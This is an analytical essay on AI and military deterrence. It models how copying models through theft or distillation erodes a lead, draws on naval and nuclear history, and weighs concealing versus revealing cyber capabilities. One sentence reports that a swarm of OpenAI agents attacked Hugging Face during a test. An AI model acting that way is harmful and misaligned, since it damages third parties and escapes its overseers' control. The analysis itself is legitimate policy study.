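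In Ding's view, a lead of a few months in models matters less than how many people can get a model working in a supply depot or a brigade headquarters. Experts disagree about whether that favours the United States or China. Those consulted for *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) doubted that China would produce major breakthroughs, but thought it might do better than the United States at building existing AI into weapons and workflows. Ding has argued almost the reverse, that China is weaker at spreading technology through its economy than its record of invention suggests. Both judgements date from 2023, before either country's armed forces had much experience with models like today's.

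### Copying a machine and copying a file

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case against the assumption that latecomers can close a military gap cheaply by free-riding on the leader's research. They compare Imperial Germany's effort to match British battleships before the First World War with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany did remarkably well, while China had still not caught up despite far better access to foreign technology, partly through cyber-espionage. The Gillis attribute the difference to an enormous increase in the complexity of weapons.

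In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli listed tiny errors that can ruin a modern weapon, including impurities in a turbine blade, cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter and the wrong water for rinsing a weld. Stolen designs often leave such details out, because the knowledge is spread among thousands of engineers and much of it is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. Gilli said that China had worked on fighter jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, which is consistent with the Gilli brothers' claim that imitation is slow and difficult but possible.

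The Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge mostly fails for a finished model. In an article for War on the Rocks, they quote former US Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A model's weights are written down completely, and a thief who copies them does not have to manufacture difficult parts such as turbine blades. Andrea Gilli himself conceded in the interview with Gady that 3D printing might make some components easier to reproduce because it puts technical details into a digital file, and model weights are already entirely digital.

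Their point about integration holds up much better. Andrea Gilli warned that an American component designed for an American aircraft might cause unexpected trouble in a Chinese one. An army that stole a rival's whole command system would have software written for somebody else's radars, radios and chain of command. Tacit knowledge still matters for adapting a model, knowing where it fails and building the next one. Frontier models may lower even these barriers, since one of the things they do best is write code that connects one system to another, but they can't make an air force and an army share their data.

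Critics also complained that the Gillis had picked unusually difficult weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that much of the military technology that spreads, such as cruise missiles, is far easier to master than a stealth fighter. It adds that governments sign treaties against proliferation because technical difficulty alone doesn't stop it. Whether the spread of AI equalises military strength therefore depends on what the software goes into. A copied guidance program may be useful in a cheap drone within weeks, but equally advanced software does little for a state that can't build the submarine it was meant to steer.

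### How much computing, and how soon

Two powers that run the same model can still differ in National Inference Compute, a measure that Pruet and colleagues propose. Pruet and colleagues also define Compute Mobilization Latency, the delay before a government can put the country's civilian computing to national use.

A country with less AI capacity can have the advantage early in a war if its armed forces can use that capacity sooner. In an example with invented numbers, country A has ten units of inference capacity, but its armed forces control only half a unit and the government needs 60 days to redirect the rest. Country B has one unit, all under military control. After 60 days, B's forces have had twice as much model output as A's. A's full capacity then becomes available, and by day 64 its forces have had more output in total than B's. The delay could decide a month-long war but would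 hardly matter in a year-long one. The United States holds most of the world's AI computing capacity, largely in private hands, so it has more to gain than any other country from a long war and from planning in advance how to transfer that capacity to military use.

The value of the extra output is much less certain. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it might jump abruptly. Some military moves look attractive several steps ahead but turn out badly later, as when a commander reroutes supplies to speed up an advance and strands the force a week afterwards. A side with enough computing power to see that far ahead can set traps that an opponent without it can't avoid. More computing power might therefore bring little benefit until the planner can see beyond the depth of a typical trap. This is a hypothesis drawn from games and planning problems, and generals know far less about the enemy's position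 than chess players do. Pruet and colleagues also note that a country could weaken itself by spending too much on the wrong kind of AI.

### A worked example

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of attrition in 1916, and it shows how copying can reverse a military balance. Suppose that every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of Blue and Red units, and let *b* and *r* be the rates at which one Blue or one Red unit destroys enemies, which serve as a measure of quality. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing and how good they are:

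d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*  and  d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

It follows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Now suppose Blue has 60 units of quality 4 and Red has 100 units of quality 1, and that the whole difference in quality comes from Blue's better software.

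| | Blue's strength | Red's strength | Result of a fight to the finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Blue has the software | 4 × 60² = 14,400 | 1 × 100² = 10,000 | Blue wins with about 33 units left |
| Red has copied it | 4 × 60² = 14,400 | 4 × 100² = 40,000 | Red wins with 80 units left |

Blue's software is as good as before, but Blue has lost its lead in quality, which was the only thing that made up for its smaller numbers. Red matches Blue's strength at a software quality of 1.44, about 15% of the way from its old software to Blue's, so a rough copy obtained through distillation might be enough.

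The result depends on how much of Blue's advantage comes from software. If better crews and sensors account for most of it, copying the software might raise Red's quality only to 1.25. Red's strength would then be 12,500, and Blue would still win. In either case, once Red has copied the software, the balance depends on what cannot be copied, here Red's numbers and Blue's crews.

Copying the software doesn't help small states much. A third country with ten units of quality 1 has a strength of 100. The copied software raises that to 400, but Red has copied it too and now has 40,000. Both have improved fourfold, so Red is still a hundred times stronger. If everyone has the same software, the balance again favours large, rich states.

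Even with equally good AI models, the United States and China would have different military advantages. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and builds far more ships than the United States. The United States has far more AI chips and more recent experience of war. China would probably gain most from such models in a long war of attrition near its own coast, and the United States in work that takes a lot of computing, such as searching through intelligence or designing new weapons.

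Lanchester's law is too crude to forecast a real war. It leaves out terrain, surprise, morale, supply and reinforcements, and it assumes that quality stays constant during the fighting and that everyone is in range. If units can fight only one against one, as in a narrow pass, strength is quality times numbers, without the square. Blue then leads 240 to 100 before the copying and still trails 240 to 400 after it. But Red needs a quality of 2.4 to draw level, so a rough imitation is no longer enough. Analysts who fitted Lanchester's equations to daily losses in the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes found that neither version matched the data well. Nobody has a good way to measure how much "quality" a language model adds to an army.

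### When both sides have more of everything

Lanchester's equations also don't distinguish between attacking and defending. That distinction matters for deterrence because two equally strong states are safe from each other only if an attack is likely to fail. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine what happens when attacker and defender increase their investment in the same proportion. AI could have that effect, since software is easy to copy and both sides can run more of it. They find that in several kinds of conflict, this growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

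Their model of an invasion has a front with a number of points at which the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose and spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates, but only so many troops fit at one point before they get in each other's way. In one version the front has ten points, at most one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders it has to overcome. If both sides have the same total force, the model gives these results:

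| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With two units each, for example, the attacker fills two points, and at each it loses 0.4 of a unit and gets 0.6 through. As the forces grow, the defender covers the whole front more thickly, while the attacker reaches the limit on crowding. That limit also weakens the Lanchester example. If only 60 of Red's 100 units fit on the battlefield, the other 40 can replace losses but cannot add to Red's firepower.

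Software flaws follow the same pattern. Suppose a system has ten undiscovered flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. If each finds one, the attacker will have, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. These figures hold only if the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if the discoveries overlap, and they think highly optimised tools might well find the same flaws. If so, the copying of models helps defenders in one way, because attackers who use the same model as the defender should find many of the same flaws.

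*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable result depends on organisations investing in their defence, which leading technology companies do but many others don't. Epoch AI's Firefox test also showed that finding a flaw doesn't fix it on every machine.

Missile defence works differently, because doubling both arsenals doubles the damage. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of success, an average of three missiles out of 10 get through, and 30 out of 100. Growth in both arsenals would eventually favour the defender only if it could launch enough interceptors to form something like a solid wall, and they would probably collide with one another before then. Swarms of defensive drones might form such a wall, since drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel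 and Dafoe call that outcome plausible but far from certain.

The spread of AI could therefore favour defenders on the ground and attackers in a missile exchange, within the same war. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that even within one domain, people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including cost, damage, difficulty and the temptation to attack, and it questions whether an overall verdict is of much use. A general would do better to ask which objectives become easier to take or hold.

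### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of what happens when both sides can copy each other's cheap, software-heavy weapons. Ukraine's government says its industry made more than two million drones in 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached their targets. The Gillis were partly right about drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away, which now looks like a misjudgement. But he also said that drones needed supporting infrastructure that most countries lacked and were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, as the losses to jamming have shown.

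The best-documented use of AI in Ukraine is the modest one of keeping a drone on course for the last stretch of its flight when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this onboard software raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures come from the Ukrainian side, and hit rates vary widely along the front. If the figures are even roughly right, the software multiplies the value of each drone by at least as much as in the Lanchester example.

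The advantage has spread to both sides. Ukraine's security service said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases used AI to carry on after losing their signal. That month, Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for targets and runs on a small commercial computer with an Nvidia chip. Neither side needed frontier AI for this. The programs are small enough for a cheap board, which helps explain why they spread so fast.

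With drones on both sides watching the front in Ukraine, neither army made a large breakthrough in 2024 or 2025. This resembles the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model. It also resembles Horowitz's account of the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it and helped produce the trenches of the First World War once both sides did. But mines, artillery and shortages of infantry would have slowed both armies anyway, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the effects of these other factors.

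US forces used Claude, a frontier model, in the 2026 conflict with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools were helping his forces sift large amounts of data in seconds, and that humans made the final decisions on what to strike. His account supports the claim that AI speeds up staff work, but it doesn't show whether the campaign would have gone differently without AI, or how many targets analysts would have missed.

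The military balance in that war was lopsided for reasons that access to the same AI model would not have changed. Even with that model and enough chips to run it, Iran would still have had an air force that flies many aircraft built before 1979. Yet American superiority in both AI and aircraft did not prevent a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran relied on missiles, drones, mines and its location beside the strait.

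## What does it cost to deter through superiority when there are several rivals?

People who want to deter through superiority in AI have in mind a much larger advantage than the United States had over Iran in 2026. They want democracies to be so far ahead that a rival sees no point in fighting.

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

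Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of vast numbers of scientists and engineers, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would give as much advantage as the coalition's lead of two or three decades. He thinks such a lead could even let the leading power destroy a rival's nuclear forces, though that would require finding the rival's submarines and mobile missiles.

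He also wants a lead for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it controls its AI, but a country two months ahead would not dare to. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for rules against proliferation.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could work without such a lead. The nuclear powers could safely agree to cuts in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building a few more. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough.

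Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has made a similar case. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* summarises an interview from early 2025 in which he proposed keeping a two-year lead over China through export controls and using some of that time to work on safeguards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries as they accept its standards.

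Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fear that a dictator with the best AI could make his rule permanent, using surveillance and robotic police that would obey every order. They also have money at stake. Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese firms he wants to restrict.

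### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei has since changed his mind about how fast developers should improve their models. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in September he called on developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But he still wants American firms to keep their lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that they can slow down only as far as this lead allows, and that tighter controls on chips and better protection of models could widen it over three to five years.

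In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, while insisting that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead of seven months. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind would use up nearly all of that lead. Both men made their case for a two-year lead, which the United States does not have.

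The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. These goals conflict less than they seem to, because slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. Conversely, Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic's efforts to lead by example prompt others to race towards superintelligence too.

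In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and logistics also matter, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China's reaction would affect the cost of superiority, because a rival that feels threatened will spend more to catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because a race makes war and loss of control over AI more likely, the winner would suffer from both,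 and winning might not bring domination. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that a state can influence whether its opponent races.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that at most one state can win, and that it might not be the United States. The chance of losing rises with the number of competitors. If four states were equally likely to win, each would have a 75% chance of losing.

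### How the price of a lead rises with the number of rivals

Suppose a leader builds a new generation of AI and *n* rivals try to match it, each taking *T* months on average, independently of the others. Suppose also that a rival that is still behind has the same chance of catching up in the coming month however long it has been trying. The time each rival takes then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that a given rival is still behind after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*T*).

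The probability that all *n* rivals are still behind after *t* months is e^(−*nt*/*T*), the same as for a single rival with an average wait of *T*/*n*. So the leader can expect to be the only one with the capability for *T*/*n* months. After the first rival succeeds, the next takes another *T*/(*n* − 1) months on average, and so on. If *T* is 12 months and there are three rivals, then on average the first catches up after 4 months, the second 6 months later and the last 12 months after that, for a total of 22 months.

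The table assumes, to keep the arithmetic easy, that a generation costs $30 billion.

| Rivals | Average months of sole possession | Cost of each of those months | Average months until the last rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $2.5 billion | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | $5 billion | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | $7.5 billion | 22 |
| 5 | 2.4 | $12.5 billion | about 27 |

A leader that always wants a capability no rival has must start a new generation whenever a rival catches up. That costs about $30 billion a year against one rival and $90 billion against three. The leader's chance of keeping a capability to itself for a full year also falls, from 37% against one rival to 5% against three. To keep its average lead at 12 months against three rivals, as it is against one, it would have to slow each rival's average catch-up time from 12 months to 36.

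Followers also pay less than the leader. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of building a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival that waits a year could match a $30 billion model for $7.5 billion, and three rivals could do so for $22.5 billion together, still less than the leader spent. A similar cost advantage led American planners to give up on shielding their cities from Soviet missiles.

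The model exaggerates the problem in some ways. Superiority doesn't always require sole possession, since a leader with three rivals still stays ahead of the slowest for 22 months on average. If the leader fears only one rival, it may not care when the other two catch up, unless they would help the one it fears. The result also depends on how much the rivals' times vary, because with more rivals it's likelier that one succeeds unusually early. If each rival were equally likely to take any time between 6 and 18 months, sole possession would fall only from an average of 12 months against one rival to 9 against three. If every rival took exactly 12 months, extra rivals would not shorten it at all.

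### When the rivals copy from the same source

The assumption that rivals succeed independently is clearly false for AI, since they all learn from the same few leading models. Suppose they all depend on a single method, such as distilling the leader's public model, which takes 12 months on average to produce a match, so they all catch up together. The leader then has the capability to itself for 12 months, at a cost of $2.5 billion a month, whether it has one rival or ten. But it loses its lead over the slowest rival after 12 months, which is 10 months sooner than it would with three independent rivals.

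If three rivals work separately but the first to succeed publishes its model's weights, as most leading Chinese firms do with their best models, the leader gets the worst of both cases. Its sole possession lasts only four months, and the other two rivals catch up on the same day as the first if they have the chips to run the model.

Copying also shortens *T*. ChinaTalk estimates that it cuts China's lag from 13–14 months to 6–7. At the midpoints of those ranges, copying raises the cost of each month's lead over China from about $2.2 billion to $4.6 billion for a $30 billion generation. Security may therefore be a better investment than a bigger model, because blocking one method of copying slows every rival that uses it. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI claims that after it improved its defences, its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.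 But ChinaTalk also cites research showing that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the question, the answer and a short summary, so rivals may be able to get around such defences.

### Who pays for the American lead

Even $7.5 billion a month is small next to what American companies are spending on AI. Goldman Sachs projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $764 billion in 2026, or about $64 billion a month. The two figures measure different things, because most of the cloud companies' money goes on data centres that will serve paying customers and several generations of models. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country.

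The US government pays very little of this. The cloud companies pay for much of it with revenue from advertising, software and cloud services, and get the rest from lenders and shareholders who expect AI to be profitable. So taxpayers don't pay most of the price of superiority in the model, which gives the United States a large advantage over a country that has to fund an arms race out of taxes.

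But commercial funding makes the lead harder to keep. A company has to let customers use a model to earn money from it, and a customer can distill it. Cheap copies then reduce the company's revenue. Kumari cites data from the measurement firm Larridin suggesting that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. If enough customers switch, American companies will have less money for the next generation. The government could protect the lead by reserving the best models for the armed forces, but it might then have to replace the lost sales with public money.

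Trying to stay ahead also creates diplomatic problems for Washington. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes the main difficulty as holding China back without provoking it to restrict rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles and drones. China has already used rare earths to make President Trump retreat from tariffs of more than 100%. American data centres also rely on Chinese components. To stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips abroad, the United States would have to monitor data centres across South-East Asia and in Japan.

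Staying ahead would become harder as the number of rivals grew, because several possible rivals make things that the leader needs. The United States can deny chips to China partly because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cooperate. If the United States treated the European Union as another rival, it would depend on a rival for its chipmaking machines.

### Britain's two-power standard

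Britain spent decades trying to stay ahead of several naval rivals at once. In 1889 Parliament approved £21.5 million for 70 warships, ten of them battleships, and the government adopted the rule that the Royal Navy should be at least as strong as the next two navies combined, which were then the French and the Russian. Ministers hoped the programme's size would discourage competition. But France and Russia kept building and became allies, and in 1894 Britain began another programme, costing about £31 million.

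Under a two-power standard, a country must be as strong as its two main rivals combined, so those rivals decide how much it has to spend. Britain had to build a battleship for every one that France or Russia built. Only one country can meet such a standard, since three powers cannot each be as strong as the other two combined. By 1904 Britain was spending more than twice as much on its navy as in 1889, and the German, American and Japanese navies were all growing.

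Britain lowered this cost largely by reducing the number of its rivals. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Japan had meanwhile destroyed most of Russia's fleet, and British planners stopped treating the United States as a likely enemy. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, announced a new standard that Britain could afford: 60% more modern battleships than Germany alone. Amodei's coalition would save money in a similar way, since its members would no longer have to outspend a country that joined.

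HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, is the closest naval equivalent to a new generation of AI. It had ten heavy guns when most battleships had four, and it was faster than any of them. It cost only slightly more than earlier battleships but made them all obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than anyone else. Critics complained that the navy had thrown away its lead. Admiral Fisher, who had pushed for the ship, believed that rivals were about to build something similar and that Britain should build one first. He had reason to think so, since the US Congress had authorised two battleships with only heavy main guns in 1905, and Japan had designed one.

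Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, 34 months after Britain's. The first American one followed in January 1910. Brazil received its first from a British shipyard that same month, because British shipbuilders sold warships abroad to sustain their business. AI companies that sell access to their models are in a similar position.

The three countries had waited 34, 37 and 37 months. In the cost model, the last of three rivals takes on average five and a half times as long as the first, but here it took barely a tenth longer. Luck mattered less than the model assumes, because every country could see Britain's ship and the first German, American and Brazilian ones each took more than two years to build. The additional rivals therefore barely shortened Britain's lead.

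Britain won the race that followed, but it caused some political trouble at home. In 1909 the public feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. The government had been divided over whether to build four dreadnoughts that year or six, and it ended up with eight. The secret German ships turned out not to exist. To pay for battleships and old-age pensions, the government proposed higher taxes on the rich. The House of Lords rejected them, which caused a constitutional crisis.

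By August 1914 Britain had roughly three modern capital ships for every two of Germany's. This superiority kept the German fleet in port for most of the war. It did not prevent the war, because Germany expected to win on land.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States had more complete superiority between July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or roughly $40 million for each of the 49 months of monopoly. The bomb also saved money by making President Truman more comfortable about cutting the armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years.

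American leaders got less out of their nuclear monopoly than one might expect. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June the Soviet Union cut off the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The United States had only about 50 bombs then, and crews needed days to assemble them. It supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

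Some historians credit the American nuclear monopoly with keeping the Berlin crisis under control, since Soviet forces harassed the transport aircraft but did not shoot them down. Others doubt that Stalin ever meant to risk a war, whether or not the United States had the bomb. Either way, the monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade. A threat to destroy Soviet cities was hard to believe in a dispute over road and rail access to Berlin.

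The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month. Their scientists were very capable, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which they copied. Britain followed in 1952 and France in 1960. The three rivals therefore took 49, 87 and 175 months from the first American test. These times are much more spread out than they were for the dreadnought, and closer to what the cost model predicts. Nuclear secrecy meant that espionage helped one rival far more than the others, and France did not make a serious effort until the 1950s.

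### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

After 1949 several countries had nuclear weapons, but some had many more than others, and political scientists have tried to measure whether having more helped. Two studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* gave answers that seem to conflict.

Matthew Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that superiority helps because the stronger side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks. Suppose a state gains 1 by winning a crisis, gets nothing by backing down and loses *C* in a nuclear war. It does better to stand firm when the probability of war is below 1/(1 + *C*). If *C* is 9 for one state and 19 for the other, the first will accept a risk of up to 10% and the second only 5%, so the second should give way first.

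Kroenig tested whether having more warheads helps a state in a crisis, using 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases (54%), compared with 4 of 26 (15%) for the side with fewer. The difference remained when he controlled for conventional military strength.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats that states made between 1918 and 2001 to compel other states to do something, such as give up territory. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%. After controlling for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons make such threats more effective. They acknowledged that the weapons may still be useful for deterrence.

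Sechser and Fuhrmann object that a state can achieve its goals in a crisis for reasons unrelated to its arsenal, so Kroenig hasn't shown that nuclear superiority caused the victories he counts. Kroenig replies that their study mostly addresses a different question. It covers many threats against countries without nuclear weapons, leaves out crises in which nobody made an explicit demand, and compares states that have nuclear weapons with states that don't, while he compares larger arsenals with smaller ones.

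Kroenig's results also rest on few cases. His 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted once for each state, and some pairs come from the same crisis. If four of the stronger side's 14 victories had gone to the weaker side, the success rates would have been 38% for the stronger side and 31% for the weaker.

The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to tell who is right. In 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, as Kroenig's theory predicts. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Twenty years later, six of his senior advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been decisive, since even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have done unbearable damage.

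Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding does little to weaken the case for deterring through superiority, because it concerns compellence. It is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to get China to accept rules on AI. He could answer that a large lead in AI would be more useful than a large nuclear arsenal, because its holder could win without killing millions of people or losing its own cities, but no case in either dataset can test that.

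A rival must also know that it is behind for superiority to deter it. David Logan's *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022) criticises studies of this kind for only counting warheads, even though governments judged the nuclear balance in several ways and often had poor information about it. Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree even more about the balance in AI, partly because tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two states could each believe they were ahead.

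## How can a state deter with software that its rivals can copy?

A state could correct a rival's mistaken view of the balance by showing its weapons. This works for nuclear missiles because seeing one doesn't help a rival stop it. The Soviet Union, for example, drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés. Software is harder to show off. If a state proves that it can switch off a rival's radars through a flaw in their code, the rival's engineers will look for the flaw and fix it. The rival may also copy the technique or train its crews to fight without radar. If the state says nothing, it keeps its weapon, but the weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists.

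In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) call weapons like this clandestine capabilities. Such a weapon may stop working once the target understands it. Green and Long mention alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these attacks exploit, it could fix them. The paper's title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but has not yet told the world about it. Keeping that machine secret is a blunder, because it would work just as well if everybody knew about it.

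### When it pays to reveal

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state sometimes does better by revealing a secret military capability, depending on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how quickly its rival could respond. Most scholars had assumed that states keep such capabilities secret.

| | The rival can fix the weakness quickly | The rival would need a long time |
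|---|---|---|
| The state has no other way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| The state has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

An alleged American programme of the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, belongs in the top left corner. According to East German intelligence sources, it was meant to disrupt Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington kept quiet. An American disclosure in 1983 belongs in the bottom right corner. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were too inflexible to overhaul their communications.

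A state may have reason to hide a capability at one time and reveal it at another. Green and Long's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) describes how the US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the navy guarded this ability closely because it gave the United States a warning of war that it could not get elsewhere, and the Soviet Union could have responded fairly easily. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed the secret. The Soviet Union built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, where it could protect them, and the United States took years to recover some of its ability to find them. By the 1980s American admirals were discussing that ability fairly openly with Congress, because they had concluded that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever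 they learned. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show Moscow that the American advantage was too great to overcome.

Long thinks this worked fairly well, but it's hard to separate the effect of the admirals' testimony from everything else that discouraged Soviet leaders in the 1980s. He also expects revelation to be less useful in a crisis than in peacetime. A rival that backs down in a crisis can fix the weaknesses it has seen and return two years later, unless the other state has used the time to secure what it gained.

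Suppose a hidden capability is worth *v* a month to its owner, and that it lasts 12 months if concealed and three if shown. Showing it gives up nine months of use, worth 9*v*, so the state gains only if the added deterrence is worth more than that. If a war would do the state 100*v* of harm, the demonstration has to reduce the chance of war by more than nine percentage points.

Copying can lower or raise this figure. If rivals would discover the capability themselves after four months, the state loses only one month's value by showing it, and a deterrent gain of just over *v* is enough to justify doing so. A state that expects to lose its lead soon therefore has less reason to keep the capability secret. But a rival that learns the technique can also use it. If the demonstration lets a rival do *v* of damage a month for six months, which it could not have done otherwise, the gain has to exceed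 15*v*.

A state loses less if it reveals a capability late in its useful life. If the capability would expire in the twelfth month, revealing it in the ninth loses at most three months of use. In practice, no state knows the expiry date that precisely, and a clever rival will suspect that any weapon on display is nearly obsolete.

### Why cyber weapons make poor threats

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, treat cyber weapons as an extreme case of an old problem, which is that a state can lose a military advantage by revealing it. Japan and the United States might both have preferred a deal to a war, but Japan could not have used its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat to get one, because the United States could not credibly have promised to leave its fleet where it was.

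A cyber threat detailed enough to convince the target usually reveals what the target needs to fix, while a vague one sounds like a bluff. Disclosure can waste a large investment. Stuxnet, the program that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber weapons are much more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an opponent. They place nuclear weapons at the opposite extreme, because a government can reveal a lot about its missiles and still expect one to get through.

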